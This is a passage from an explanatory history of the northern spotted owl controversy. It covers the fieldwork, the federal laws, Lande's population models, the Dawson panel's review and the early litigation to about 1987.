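# Conservation science in the legal and political fights over the northern spotted owl

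## The owl, the forests, the laws and the new science

The northern spotted owl (*Strix occidentalis caurina*) lives in the conifer forests that run from southern British Columbia to northern California. From the late 1980s, it was the subject of a long series of U.S. lawsuits over logging on federal land. Environmental groups argued that the owl could not survive without old forest, the timber industry disputed how much it needed, and judges had to decide whether federal agencies had justified further cutting. The government listed the owl as a threatened species in June 1990. By 1992, district judges had permanently halted timber sales on federal lands within its range. In *Scientists, Judges, and Spotted Owls*, a history critical of the winning side, Swedlow (2003) ranks this result among the most significant policy changes that federal judges have ever helped bring about. The Clinton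 administration's Northwest Forest Plan followed.

Much of the evidence in these cases came from mathematical models of the owl population. The models were new and relied on field data about a bird that hardly anyone had studied before 1969.

### The owl and its forest

The northern spotted owl is medium-sized and dark brown, with dark eyes, whitish spots on the head and neck and white mottling on the breast. It hunts mostly at night for flying squirrels, woodrats and mice, and by day it roosts in a tree, often near its nest. According to *Ancient Forests, Spotted Owls, and Modern Public Land Law* (Blumm, 1991), written by a law professor in the middle of the litigation, the owl needs old forest, especially dead standing trees, to nest and rear its young.

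Old growth is forest usually 200 or more years old, with large trees, several canopy layers, standing dead trees and fallen logs. Some trees on the Pacific slope reach 300 feet. The original forest there covered about 70,000 square miles across Canada and the United States, and by 1991 only about a tenth of the American part remained. Almost all of that stood on public land, where nearly all the logging had taken place since the Second World War. Across the country, the yearly cut from national forests rose from 2 billion board feet in 1940 to 12 billion in 1966, on figures in Tuholske and Brennan (1994), *The National Forest Management Act*. (A board foot is a plank one foot square and one inch thick.)

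By the 1980s loggers in the Pacific Northwest were cutting about two square miles of old growth every week, as Scott (2020) reported in *‘Timber Wars’ episode 3*, a broadcast history from Oregon Public Broadcasting. That is roughly 67,000 acres a year. Blumm put the remaining old growth on public land at four million acres, with less than a quarter of it protected. At that rate of cutting, the unprotected part would have lasted about 45 years, toward the upper end of the range of estimates that Blumm reports, twenty to fifty years.

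Until the 1970s foresters thought of old growth as a biological desert, and even environmentalists defended it mainly for its scenery and wilderness recreation. Biologists then began to trace how its species depended on each other. Blumm gives the example of fungi that live on the roots of Douglas firs. Young trees without the fungi seem to die within a few years. Mice and squirrels dig up the fungi, eat them and spread them through the forest in their droppings, and spotted owls eat the mice and squirrels. A fall in owl numbers might therefore be a sign of problems lower in the food chain.

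Because of this kind of reasoning, the owl became an official "management indicator species", an animal whose numbers are supposed to reveal the condition of a whole forest. One species could not reliably do that. When the Forest Service rewrote its planning rule in 2012, it abandoned indicator species and conceded that current science did not support using one species as a surrogate for others, as Wearn (2020) recounts in *Protecting Biodiversity on National Forests*. But the owl was also useful to people who wanted to save the trees, because in the 1980s few laws protected old forest and several protected animals.

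### Eric Forsman's fieldwork

In the summer of 1969 Eric Forsman, an undergraduate studying wildlife at Oregon State University, was working at a Forest Service guard station east of Eugene. One evening he heard a call that sounded almost like a dog barking. He imitated it and the owl answered. After a few more nights of hooting, a pair landed in front of his cabin. Oregon had only about 25 historical records of the species at the time, Forsman told Scott. Nobody had found a nest there, and observers had seen young at just one site.

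Forsman's survey method grew out of that encounter. He and a friend drove old logging roads at night, hooted, and listened for replies. Spotted owls are territorial, so they tend to answer what they take for an intruder. They also showed no fear of people. If Forsman offered an owl a mouse, it often carried the mouse straight to its nest, and he could follow. The project became his graduate thesis, and he spent nearly three years searching western Oregon for owls and examining their pellets to learn what they ate. Most wildlife biologists at the time studied deer, elk and other game, so even basic facts about a bird nobody hunted were new.

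For his doctoral research, Forsman moved into a trailer at the Andrews Experimental Forest and fitted owls with small harnesses that held radio transmitters. The transmitters showed where the owls went and how much ground they used, whereas calling at night shows only where an owl answers. After a year of tracking, he had found that the owls lived almost exclusively in old growth.

Timber industry researchers thought the sampling behind this conclusion was skewed. In 1986 an industry research body, the National Council on Air and Stream Improvement, hired the biologist Larry Irwin to study the owl. He and his colleagues objected that Forsman and Charles Meslow, a Fish and Wildlife Service scientist, had surveyed only from roads on federal land. This missed roadless wilderness, and federal land was mostly forest that was either recently cut or very old. Irwin's group sampled private land too,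 across the full range of forest types, and concluded that owls were also living in second growth, the forest that regrows after logging. Government and university scientists replied that these birds had moved there after loggers cut nearby old growth, and that they would not persist.

The objection had some force. A survey that compares fresh clear-cuts with ancient stands can show that owls avoid clear-cuts, but not whether they could breed for generations in an 80-year-old stand. Finding an owl in such a stand does not settle the question either, because a long-lived bird can survive for years in a place where it fails to replace itself. *The Spotted Owl and the Contested Moral Landscape of the Pacific Northwest* (Proctor, 1999) reports that the Wilderness Society, an environmental group, dismissed sightings from second growth in California, arguing that coastal redwoods develop the structure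 of old growth much sooner than other forests in the owl's range. Researchers would have had to follow marked birds for years to choose between the two explanations.

### How the findings reached the agencies

Federal agencies acted long before anyone had such data. Forsman's supervisor, Howard Wight, chaired the university's department of wildlife sciences and also directed a Fish and Wildlife Service research unit on the same campus. Within five months of Forsman starting his graduate work, Wight was telling his superiors in the agency that the owl depended on old growth and that logging endangered it. Within seven months, he had persuaded the head of the Fish and Wildlife Service to take the matter to the heads of the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management, who were to order their staff in the Pacific Northwest to protect the owl. This happened in 1972 and 1973, according to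 Swedlow.

Forsman and Meslow also campaigned for the owl. Forsman wrote to the officials who managed land where he found owls, testified at public hearings and argued on the opinion pages of his local newspaper. Within fourteen months of the start of Forsman's research, Oregon had set up an interagency task force to inventory the owls and their habitat.

Swedlow complains that regulation began almost as soon as research did, and he is right about the dates. A five-month student project cannot show that a species is declining, because that takes repeated counts over many years. Wight inferred that the owls were probably in trouble because they lived in old forest, which loggers were removing quickly. This was a good reason to worry and to start counting, but it gave no rate of decline and no figure for how much forest would be enough. Lawyers and biologists would spend the next twenty years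 arguing about both.

Forsman has not claimed to be neutral. He told Scott he knew people would lose jobs because of his work, but that plenty of people already spoke for humans and somebody had to speak for the owls.

### Three agencies and three laws

The three agencies had different jobs. The Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, managed the thirteen national forests with owl habitat. Timber sales had been central to its mission since Gifford Pinchot, its first chief, set out in 1905 to prevent a national shortage of wood. The Bureau of Land Management, in the Department of the Interior, managed other old forest in Oregon. According to a Wilderness Society figure that Proctor reports, the two agencies together controlled over 80 percent of the owl's remaining habitat. The Fish and Wildlife Service, also in Interior, decided which species needed legal protection and had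 no timber programme there to defend.

For most of the twentieth century, outsiders had little chance of overturning a Forest Service decision in court. A 1960 statute told the agency to manage for recreation, wildlife and water as well as timber, but it set no standard that a judge could apply. Tuholske and Brennan quote one appeals court's remark that the law breathed "discretion at every pore". Three later statutes gave outsiders a better chance of winning.

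The **Endangered Species Act** of 1973 is the strictest of the laws involved. Anyone may petition the Fish and Wildlife Service to list a species as endangered (in danger of extinction) or threatened (likely to become so in the foreseeable future). The Service must decide on biological evidence alone, without weighing the economic cost. Once it lists a species, nobody may harm or kill the animals, and no federal agency may take an action likely to jeopardise the species' survival or damage its critical habitat, the areas designated as essential to it. Other agencies must consult the Service before they act. This in effect gives the Service a veto, which Blumm calls unprecedented in American environmental law.

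The National Forest Management Act of 1976 requires a management plan for each national forest. For wildlife, Congress required only that plans provide for a diversity of plant and animal communities, consistent with the forests' other uses. The Forest Service set a much more demanding requirement in its planning rules. With help from a committee of scientists convened in 1977, it issued the rules in 1979 and revised them in 1982 (Schultz 2013, *Wildlife Conservation Planning Under the United States Forest Service's 2012 Planning Rule*).

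The 1982 viability regulation, as published by the U.S. Forest Service, requires managers to maintain viable populations of existing native vertebrates. A viable population has enough breeding animals, spread widely enough, to ensure that it continues to exist "well distributed in the planning area". Managers must also provide habitat for at least a minimum number of breeding animals, arranged so that the animals can interact.

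The regulation does not specify the minimum number, a period of years or an acceptable risk of extinction. Biologists had to choose all three for each species, and plaintiffs could challenge whatever they chose. Swedlow argues that the agency's own biologists had written a standard the agency was almost bound to fail, and had thereby given themselves a kind of legal insurance policy.

The **National Environmental Policy Act** of 1969 requires a federal agency to study the likely environmental effects of a major action before taking it, compare alternatives and publish the results in an environmental impact statement. The agency may still choose a damaging option if it has been honest about the damage. For the owl, the most useful part was that significant new information can require an agency to prepare a supplemental impact statement. By 1991, forest planning had been going on for some fifteen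 years, and ecologists had kept learning about old growth the whole time, so the Forest Service repeatedly had to defend plans based on outdated biology.

### The Legal Defense Fund's choice of laws

The Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, an environmental law organisation now called Earthjustice, ran most of the owl lawsuits. Its two central figures were the attorney Victor Sher and Andy Stahl, a resource analyst who had once lobbied for timber companies. Stahl had helped the National Wildlife Federation win a case over landslides in Oregon's Mapleton Ranger District, where a court stopped timber sales because the Forest Service had not properly studied the effects of logging. He concluded that a similar approach could work across the region.

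The Fund recruited its plaintiffs, chiefly the Seattle and Portland chapters of the Audubon Society. Stahl later described them as ordinary groups that "you could pick up on any street corner". Several national organisations did not want to take part because they feared that a fight over the owl would lead Congress to weaken the Endangered Species Act.

The Fund shared that fear, so it preferred to sue under the other two statutes. Its second reason was that judges would probably defer to the Fish and Wildlife Service on a question about owls, and the Fund did not trust that agency to stand up to the Forest Service. Judges would defer less to the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management on wildlife, so the Fund had a good chance of winning if it could put a respected outside scientist up against them.

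### What a judge could decide

The main standard for judges in these cases comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), which requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion ...". In practice, the judge asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the decision. Judges therefore did not have to work out for themselves how many owls there were or how many acres they needed. They can uphold a conclusion they doubt if the reasoning holds together, and reject one that might well be correct if the agency never explained how it got there.

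In 1988, a federal court in Seattle ruled that the Fish and Wildlife Service had acted arbitrarily in refusing to list the owl, because the agency had offered no expert analysis to support the refusal. The expert opinion before the agency contradicted its decision. The court sent the question back to the agency rather than listing the owl itself.

This standard favors whoever can show that an agency ignored something. A new scientific paper could therefore help the plaintiffs even if it was wrong, as long as it was serious enough that the agency had to respond to it.

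To stop logging while a case is under way, plaintiffs need a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids or requires an action before the full case has been heard. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers how likely the plaintiffs are to win, whether they face harm that no later judgment could repair, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to the other side, and where the public interest lies. Plaintiffs defending old growth are unusually well placed to meet this test. A judge blocked 135 timber sales in March 1989 partly because nobody could replace habitat that had taken two hundred years to form, as Blumm explains. The judge had to weigh that loss against the harm to mills and towns that needed the logs.

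### Population viability analysis

The viability regulation created a need for numerical forecasts of survival, which biologists produced using population viability analysis. This method uses a population's birth rates, death rates, movement and habitat to estimate its chance of surviving for a given period.

The basic quantity is the yearly growth factor, lambda (λ). If 90 of 100 adult female owls survive until next year and 6 young females grow up to join them, there are now 96, so lambda is 0.96 and the population is shrinking by 4 percent a year. A lambda of 1 means a steady population, and anything above 1 means growth.

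The factor applies every year, so a population of N becomes N × λ^t after t years, and small differences in λ compound. A hypothetical population of 2,500 pairs would fall to about 1,500 pairs after fifty years if λ were 0.99, and to about 325 if it were 0.96. To tell these cases apart, a field biologist has to measure the survival of a nocturnal, long-lived bird to within a few percentage points.

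Lambda describes the average, and small populations can die out even when the average looks fine. One reason is chance in individual births and deaths, which can wipe out a small population but has little effect on a large one. If every owl has an 85 percent chance of surviving the year, a group of 20 will have 17 survivors on average, but the number will typically vary by about 1.6 birds in either direction, or 9 percent. In a population of 2,000, the typical variation is only about 1 percent.

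Large size gives a population much less protection against environmental variation, because a severe winter or a crash in the number of flying squirrels affects all the owls in an area together. Fluctuation also lowers growth over time. A good year with a lambda of 1.2 followed by a bad year of 0.8 leaves the population at 96 percent of its starting size (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), even though the two lambdas average 1.

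Small populations also lose genetic diversity. Each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, so rare variants can disappear by chance. An idealised population with N breeding animals is expected to lose 1/(2N) of its remaining variation per generation, which is 1 percent for 50 breeders and 0.1 percent for 500. Relatives also mate more often, and the inbreeding can reduce survival and fertility. That lowers lambda, which shrinks the population further.

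Logging can worsen all these problems because it both shrinks a population and divides it. Twenty owls in an isolated patch of forest face the risks of a population of twenty, however many live beyond the clear-cuts. Young owls must leave home to find a vacant territory and a mate, and more of them fail when the patches are farther apart. Russell Lande, a theoretical biologist at the University of Chicago, built his model of the owl's habitat needs around this search.

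Conservation biology, which applied population theory and genetics to species at risk, was only just becoming an organised field when the owl cases began. Its professional society dates from 1985 and its journal from 1987. According to Swedlow, the only people modelling the spotted owl population in 1986 were Lande, two Forest Service biologists and the members of one panel of ornithologists.

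## The Forest Service's population targets and Russell Lande's model, 1977 to 1988

Oregon's task force set a minimum number of owls before the viability regulation required one. Its guidelines, which drew on Forsman's master's thesis, reserved 300 acres of 200-year-old forest for each of 400 pairs, a total of 120,000 acres. According to Swedlow, that was about 2 percent of the state's remaining old growth. Every federal and state land and wildlife agency in Oregon accepted the guidelines in 1978. Environmental groups objected that nobody had shown 400 pairs to be a viable population, and timber groups objected to the cost, which they put at $300,000 a pair.

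### From 400 pairs to 500

Forsman's radio tracking soon showed that 300 acres was too little. The task force raised its recommendation to 1,000 acres a pair and extended it to Washington, but even this was less than half the old growth in the tracked owls' ranges. In 1986 Dawson, Ligon and colleagues reported in *Report of the Scientific Advisory Panel on the Spotted Owl* that six pairs in Oregon had ranges averaging 6,600 acres, including 2,264 acres of old growth. Three pairs in Washington averaged 4,202 acres of old growth.

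The target number of pairs went up because Forest Service biologists, who were rewriting the agency's wildlife rules, wanted the rules to cover genetic diversity within a species as well as the variety of species. They claimed this required 500 pairs. They also required that a population be well distributed, which ended managers' hopes of meeting the owl's needs with the old growth already inside wilderness areas.

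In 1984 the Forest Service adopted a regional plan for Oregon and Washington with a target of keeping 375 owl pairs on the national forests. Each forest received a quota. To meet the target, the forests proposed about 550 separate habitat areas of 1,000 acres each.

The National Wildlife Federation, Stahl's employer at the time, and three Oregon groups appealed in October 1984, arguing that the plan would not keep the owl viable over the long term. Timber companies joined the case to argue that it protected more habitat than the owls needed. The Department of Agriculture overruled the chief of the Forest Service, who then had to prepare a supplemental impact statement. The agency's biologists needed a better justification for their numbers.

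### What the genetic rule measured

Stahl told Scott that he had tried to find the source of the figure of 500 pairs of owls. A Forest Service document cited only a personal communication from Michael Soulé, one of the founders of conservation biology, so Stahl telephoned him. By Stahl's account, Soulé said he had never recommended that number but had told the agency to look at a colleague's paper about fruit flies mating in a jar.

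Stahl was right about the fruit flies, but he left out the rule's purpose. The colleague was the geneticist Ian Franklin, who published the rule in 1980. *Neutral Genetic Diversity in Mixed Mating Systems* explains that Franklin wanted to know how large a population must be for mutation to add variation as fast as chance removes it. In a population of size N, chance removes 1/(2N) of the variation each generation. If mutation restores a share m, the two balance when N = 1/(2m). A population of 500 is therefore enough if mutation restores one part in a thousand per generation, but the population must be 5,000 if it restores one part in ten thousand.

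The evidence for the figure of 500 came from a single trait, the number of bristles on a fruit fly. Dawson and colleagues considered this a poor basis for managing owls and objected that the calculation ignored natural selection. Franklin had based the calculation on a 1976 paper by Russell Lande. Lande said only that 500 was "about the right order of magnitude", which the panel took to mean anything from 50 to 5,000.

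The N in the formula is the effective population size, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1931, rather than a head count. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* explains that Wright's formula assumed that parents contribute to the next generation at random. In reality, some parents leave many offspring and others none, so variation disappears faster than one would expect from the number of animals. According to Dawson and colleagues, an effective size of 500 often means at least 1,000 animals. The Forest Service's target of 500 pairs, or 1,000 birds, was at the bottom of that range.

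The bigger problem was that Franklin's figure of 500 concerns only whether a population can keep adapting over the long run. A companion figure of 50, drawn from the experience of animal breeders, is meant to avoid harm from inbreeding in the short run. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* describes both figures as still widely applied. Neither gives the chance that a run of hard winters or a shortage of habitat will wipe out a population within fifty years. Dawson and colleagues thought such dangers were more pressing for the owl than the loss of genetic variation.

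### How Stahl recruited Lande

Stahl could now challenge the figure of 500, but he had no alternative to offer. His father, a molecular biologist at the University of Oregon, had contacts at the National Academy of Sciences, and through them Stahl found Lande. According to an account that Swedlow quotes, Stahl asked for a paper "to prove logging hurt owls". The scholarship had to be impeccable, and the paper had to be ready in time and clear enough for a judge to understand.

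Lande knew nothing about spotted owls when he sketched his approach on a napkin at a lobster shack on the coast of Maine. Stahl then put him in touch with people who studied the bird. In his acknowledgements, Lande thanked four of them for discussion and unpublished data, including Bruce Marcot, who was building the Forest Service's own model.

Stahl also arranged the peer review. Both reviewers were favourable, and both had links to the work. George Barrowclough co-wrote a chapter with Lande on effective population size, published in 1986. Mark Shaffer, of the Fish and Wildlife Service, had written a paper that Lande relied on for part of his argument. Qualified reviewers with no such links would have been hard to find in a small field, but this was still a weaker test than review by referees chosen by a journal editor.

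The draft was ready in June 1985, and Stahl released it at a press conference. He then agreed not to use the paper in a lawsuit until the Forest Service had finished its impact statement. In return, the agency would halt six timber sales that environmentalists particularly disliked. Stahl later said that he and his colleagues already knew they could stop every sale of old growth, but held back because the public was not yet ready to support them. In the two years before anyone used the draft in court, neither the government nor the timber industry produced a critique of it. The journal *Oecologia* published the final version in 1988.

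Stahl was open about the owl's usefulness to him, saying at a law conference in 1988 that if it had not evolved in the Northwest, "we'd have to genetically engineer it". His motive is a good reason to check Lande's paper closely, but it does not make the mathematics wrong. Lande changed his estimate of the owl's decline between the draft and the published version, in a direction that did not help Stahl.

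### Growth rate and adult survival

The paper contains two models. The growth model estimates lambda, and the habitat model estimates how much old forest the owls need.

The calculation counts only females, and most researchers assumed that they first bred at three years. Let s be the share of adults that survive each year, b the number of daughters each adult female fledges a year, and l the share of those daughters that live to age three. A population changing at a steady rate then satisfies

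λ³ = sλ² + bl

On the right-hand side, sλ² stands for the surviving adults and bl for the new recruits, who hatched three years earlier.

Marcot estimated that only 12 percent of young owls survived their first year. He and his colleague Dick Holthausen found that pairs produced 0.5 young a year, so b is 0.25 if half the young are female. If s is 0.90 and young owls survive as well as adults after their first year, 100 adult females gain fewer than three recruits a year. One extra death a year among those adults would offset more than a third of the recruits.

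Lande's key assumption was about how long adult owls live. If the same share s of adults survives each year, adults live 1/(1 − s) years on average. A mean of 10 years gives s = 0.90, and the mean of 17.25 years in Lande's published paper gives s = 0.942. The table shows solutions to the equation for several lifespans, using two sets of figures for young owls that Dawson and colleagues report.

| Mean adult life | Yearly adult survival | λ with 12% first-year survival and 0.50 young per pair (Marcot and Holthausen) | λ with 19% first-year survival and 0.67 young per pair (Barrowclough and Coats) |
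|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 years | 0.85 | 0.878 | 0.906 |
| 10 years | 0.90 | 0.928 | 0.956 |
| 15 years | 0.933 | 0.962 | 0.990 |
| 17.25 years | 0.942 | 0.970 | 0.999 |

Going from the shortest lifespan to the longest raises lambda, the population growth rate, by about 9 points. Increasing first-year survival by more than half and the number of fledglings by a third raises it by only 3. Lande also argued that lifespan has the larger effect. When he put a lifespan of 17.25 years into other researchers' models, they gave growth rates close to his own.

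In the 1985 draft, Lande assumed that the owls lived about 10 years. After assuming a longer life, he dropped his claim that they were already in steep decline and concluded that the population might be stable or falling by as little as 1 percent a year, which agreed with Forsman's surveys.

The evidence for Lande's figure of 17.25 years was indirect. Larger animals tend to live longer, and on average a wild bird lives about a quarter as long as the oldest members of its species. Lande calculated a maximum age of 55 years from the spotted owl's body weight and the greatest known age of eagle owls. Another calculation, based on the spotted owl's biology, gave 72. Four times 17.25 is 69, which lies between the two, but Swedlow says it is not entirely clear how Lande arrived at his number. A constant survival rate also means that an adult owl's risk of dying does not rise with age. At s = 0.942,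 about one adult in sixty would live another 69 years.

Any spotted owl data behind the longevity estimate came from 69 birds. If each had been followed for one year, sampling error alone would mean that the true survival rate could be anywhere between about 0.89 and 1.00. Combined with the lower figures for young owls, that range allows for anything from a population decline of about 8.5 percent a year to growth of about 2.5 percent. Lande's estimate of survival among subadults, the birds between their first year and breeding age, came from seven owls, so one more death would have lowered it by 14 percentage points.

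These data could not show whether the population was shrinking. Lande advised field crews to concentrate on measuring adult survival, and the table suggests that he was right. Dawson and colleagues had recently given adult survival only third-level priority, below the survival of young birds, the age at first breeding and the birth rate.

### Marcot and Holthausen's simulation

Marcot and Holthausen were working on the same problem for the Forest Service's impact statement. They wrote a computer simulation that included chance variation in births and deaths, which Lande's equations left out. When they used the survival and birth rates that field crews had measured, the simulated population crashed quickly in every run.

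Marcot and Holthausen did not believe this result, so they raised first-year survival from 0.12 to 0.60 and the number of young per pair from 0.50 to 0.80. These changes brought the results close to the trends that biologists had seen in Oregon and California. Dawson and colleagues wrote that the new values might be about right or "wildly optimistic", and that there were no data to tell which. The panel approved of the method and expected it to become useful once better data existed. But because Marcot and Holthausen had adjusted their model to match the observed trends, they could not use it as separate evidence that the trends were real.

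Swedlow says their analysis assumed a lifespan of 10 years and showed 2,500 pairs dying out in 33 years. The 10 years cannot be a mean adult life in the sense used in the table, because with 90 percent surviving each year, about 77 of 2,500 adult females would still be alive after 33 years even if no owl ever bred again. It was probably a maximum age, at which the simulation removed every remaining owl. In a 1987 paper, Marcot and Holthausen raised the owl's life expectancy to 15 years, apparently because they accepted Lande's argument.

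Timber groups called the Forest Service's modelling worthless. They said it masked that the agency knew no more about owls than before, and they wanted more field data before any further regulation. Environmental groups agreed that the biological evidence was limited, but thought that collecting more would take too long.

### The extinction threshold

Lande thought that logging would destroy the owl population, even if it was nearly stable, because of how young owls look for a home. According to Scott, the mathematics came from pest control. One of Lande's professors had worked out how many insects a farmer must kill so that the survivors cannot recolonise the crop, and Lande applied this work to the reverse problem of keeping a population alive.

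A simple version of the argument divides the region into territories, each large enough for one pair. A share h of them contains suitable forest, and owls occupy a share p of those. A young female can settle only in a territory that is suitable and vacant, and such territories make up h(1 − p) of the region.

For the population to stay level, each female must leave, on average, one daughter who finds a territory. The amount of vacant habitat this takes depends on how many daughters survive to search and how many places each can check before she dies. Call the required share c. In a steady population,

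h(1 − p) = c

Suppose each female has 1.5 daughters who survive to search for a territory, so that two in three must succeed to keep the population stable. If c is the chance that any one territory is usable and a daughter can check five, the chance that she finds none is (1 − c)⁵. This equals one third when c is about 0.20. If she could check ten, c would need to be only about 0.10.

In this model, c depends on the owl and logging does not change it. When loggers reduce h, occupancy must fall until the vacant share returns to c. When h reaches c, the extinction threshold, the equation can hold only if p is zero, so the last owls disappear while suitable forest is still standing.

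Lande did not have to know how many territories an owl can search. If the population was steady, he could calculate c from the current situation. Old growth covered 38 percent of the national forests in Oregon and Washington, and owls occupied 44 percent of the areas that the Forest Service had set aside for them. The threshold is then 0.38 × 0.56, or 21 percent, and Lande gave a margin of 2 points either way. (Scott's broadcast rounds this up to about a quarter.)

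In the formula, occupied territories make up a fraction hp of the region, which equals h − c. Every territory's worth of forest that loggers remove therefore eliminates one pair in the long run, even if no owl was living there. At 44 percent occupancy, losing 44 percent of the old growth eventually reduces the population to zero.

This contradicted the assumption in the Forest Service's plan that reserving the land owls used would be enough to keep them. For 550 areas to hold 375 pairs, owls would have to occupy 68 percent of the areas. At the 44 percent occupancy Lande used, there would be about 242 pairs, and his model predicts that occupancy would fall further as the surrounding forest disappeared.

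### How much forest the plan would have left

According to Swedlow, Lande concluded that the owl would die out because the Forest Service planned to harvest "all but 7 to 16 percent of the remaining old growth". This figure is hard to compare with the 21 percent threshold, which is a share of the whole region. If the 7 to 16 percent is also a share of the region, the plan falls 5 to 14 percentage points short of the threshold. If it is a share of the old growth, it must be multiplied by 0.38 to convert it to a share of the region, which leaves about 3 to 6 percent of the region as old forest.

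With 44 percent occupancy, the plan fails on either reading. The choice of reading matters more for Lande's further claim that the owl would probably die out even if occupancy were as high as 60 percent. At that occupancy, the threshold would be 0.38 × 0.40, or about 15 percent. If the plan left 3 to 6 percent of the region, it would still fall far below the threshold. If it left 7 to 16 percent, the top of the range would be just above the threshold, so Lande's claim would not hold for the whole range.

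A rough check on the acreage favours the smaller amount. The 550 areas covered 550,000 acres, and Blumm estimated in 1991 that four million acres of old growth remained on public land. The areas were therefore equal to about 14 percent of the remaining old growth, which fits Swedlow's range, but only about 5 percent of the whole region, given that old growth covers 38 percent of it. The check is inconclusive because Blumm's total includes land outside the national forests and the Forest Service areas were not the only protected old growth.

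### How far to trust the threshold

Lande argued that any errors in his model probably made the owl's prospects look better than they were. The model assumed that owls had no trouble finding mates, that young birds never left the region and that inbreeding did no harm. It left out bad years and chance events, and it assumed that the reserved areas were good habitat and would remain so. If any of these assumptions was wrong, the owls would need more forest than he had calculated.

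But at least one likely error made the estimated threshold too high. Dawson and colleagues found that the Forest Service had chosen some of its areas to keep the network evenly spaced, and that some of these held no owls or did not meet the agency's minimum requirements for habitat. Counting such areas as suitable lowers the estimated occupancy, which raises the threshold. If 10 of every 100 areas had been unsuitable, the 44 occupied ones would be 49 percent of the remaining 90, and the threshold would fall to about 19 percent.

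Lande's 2-point margin of error is also small given his uncertainty. It corresponds to an error of about 5 points in occupancy, but he considered it possible that the true figure was 60 percent rather than 44.

The calculation also depends on the population being steady. If long-lived adults were holding territories where they no longer replaced themselves, current occupancy would be higher than the forest could support for long, and the real threshold would be higher than 21 percent. With the first draft's 10-year lifespan, the table shows the population shrinking by 4 to 7 percent a year, and Lande could hardly have treated it as steady. The published paper used a longer lifespan and gave up the claim of a steep decline, which made the habitat model more consistent with the growth model.

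Lande assumed that young owls would fail to find territories if the forest was too sparse. Nobody had observed this happening, as the zoologist Mark Boyce later complained in court. The assumption was reasonable for a territorial bird, and it supports the general conclusion that reserving only the occupied sites is not enough, but it does not support a threshold as exact as 21 percent.

### The Dawson panel's hedge

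In 1985 the National Audubon Society, with money from an anonymous donor, asked for an independent review of the science. The presidents of two ornithological societies chose six scientists who had taken no part in the controversy, with William Dawson of the University of Michigan as chair. The panel held hearings in California and Washington that December and finished its report in May 1986.

The panel showed why the field data could not be taken at face value. With 12 percent of young owls surviving their first year, 80 percent of older birds surviving each year and 0.5 young per pair, each female would replace herself with only 0.094 daughters. Three thousand pairs would be gone in four generations, or about 20 years. But if those rates had always applied, there would have been more than 38 million pairs 20 years earlier, which the panel called "an absurdity".

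The method exaggerated the problem somewhat because it treated each generation as dying before the next one bred. For the same inputs, the yearly equation gives a lambda of about 0.83, which would leave roughly 70 pairs after 20 years. It also implies about 130,000 pairs 20 years earlier, still 44 times the starting number, so the conclusion holds. Either the researchers had happened to work in bad years, or conditions had recently become much worse, or both.

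The panel's remark about "wildly optimistic" values refers to Marcot and Holthausen's inputs, though Swedlow presents the panel's doubts as if they were about estimates like Lande's. The panel did not review Lande's threshold, and the bibliography of the Dawson report does not include his owl paper. The panel's complaint about poor data does apply to Lande too.

Despite its doubts, the panel called 1,500 pairs "an absolute minimum" for Washington, Oregon, northwest California and the Sierra Nevada, where surveys had confirmed about 2,000. It recommended 4,500 acres of old growth for each pair in Washington, 2,500 in Oregon and northwest California, and 1,400 in the Sierra Nevada. The panel set these figures a little above the averages from radio tracking because a reserve of average size is too small for a pair that needs more than the average.

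The panel reached the figure of 1,500 without a formula. It compared the owl with other rare birds, several of which had similar numbers and were officially endangered, and was "marginally comfortable" with the figure only because the owl was spread over such a large area. It also looked at how earlier extinctions had happened. The heath hen, a grouse of the eastern United States, was down to 50 birds when it got a refuge on the island of Martha's Vineyard in 1908. By 1915 there were about 2,000. Then a fire burned through the breeding grounds, a hard winter brought an influx of goshawks, and domestic turkeys introduced a disease. The last heath hen died unseen some time after March 1932.

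The panel reasoned that reserving too little forest would be a worse mistake than reserving too much. The government could always allow more logging later, once research had shown that this was safe. But if it reserved too little, the trees would take centuries to replace, and the owl population might fall too low to recover. The panel therefore treated uncertainty as a reason to protect more forest, and wanted its acreages relaxed only where research had established "unquestionably" that this would do no harm.

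That is a sensible way to treat an irreversible loss, but it does not determine how many pairs to protect. The same reasoning would have supported 1,800 pairs, or all 2,000. It also leaves out the cost of waiting, which fell on mills and logging towns. At 2,500 acres each, 1,500 pairs would need 3.75 million acres, more than seven times the 500,000 acres that the Forest Service would have protected for 500 pairs.

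Lande thought that only a plan that kept "the great majority" of the remaining old growth would work, and he cited the panel's plan as an example of the kind that might. The two recommendations are also numerically consistent. The panel would have accepted a 25 percent fall in the number of pairs, and by Lande's formula, losing just 11 percent of the old growth is enough to cause a fall that large.

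According to *Of Spotted Owls, Old Growth, and New Policies* (Marcot and Thomas, 1997), the Forest Service completed its impact statement and issued its decision in 1988. The agency continued to rely on separate areas for one to three pairs each. Two years later, a federal team that included Forsman and Meslow concluded that this system was "a prescription for the extinction of spotted owls" in much of their range. One reason given in *A Conservation Strategy for the Northern Spotted Owl* (Thomas, Forsman and colleagues, 1990) was close to Lande's: when the owls in an isolated area die, only young birds from elsewhere can replace them, and many never arrive.

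## Expert evidence in the first court cases, 1987 to 1992

The Legal Defense Fund sued the Fish and Wildlife Service in Seattle for refusing to list the owl, and sued the Bureau of Land Management in Portland for refusing to update its environmental reviews. Both agencies answered that the science was too weak to act on, and the judges compared that answer with what the agencies' own biologists had written.

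### The petitions and the refusal to list

The Fund had not wanted to ask for a listing so early. Stahl had helped talk two teenage brothers out of a petition because he feared a backlash against the Endangered Species Act, but he could not dissuade GreenWorld, a Massachusetts group of about twenty active members whose director distrusted the big environmental organisations. According to Swedlow, GreenWorld's first petition, in October 1986, misspelled the owl's scientific name, and the Service rejected it because it did not contain the word "petition". GreenWorld filed a second petition in January 1987, drawing on the Dawson panel's report. In March the Service accepted that the group had presented substantial evidence, which required the agency to conduct a full status review. The Fund then wrote its own petition, based on Lande's paper, and filed it in August for 28 environmental groups.

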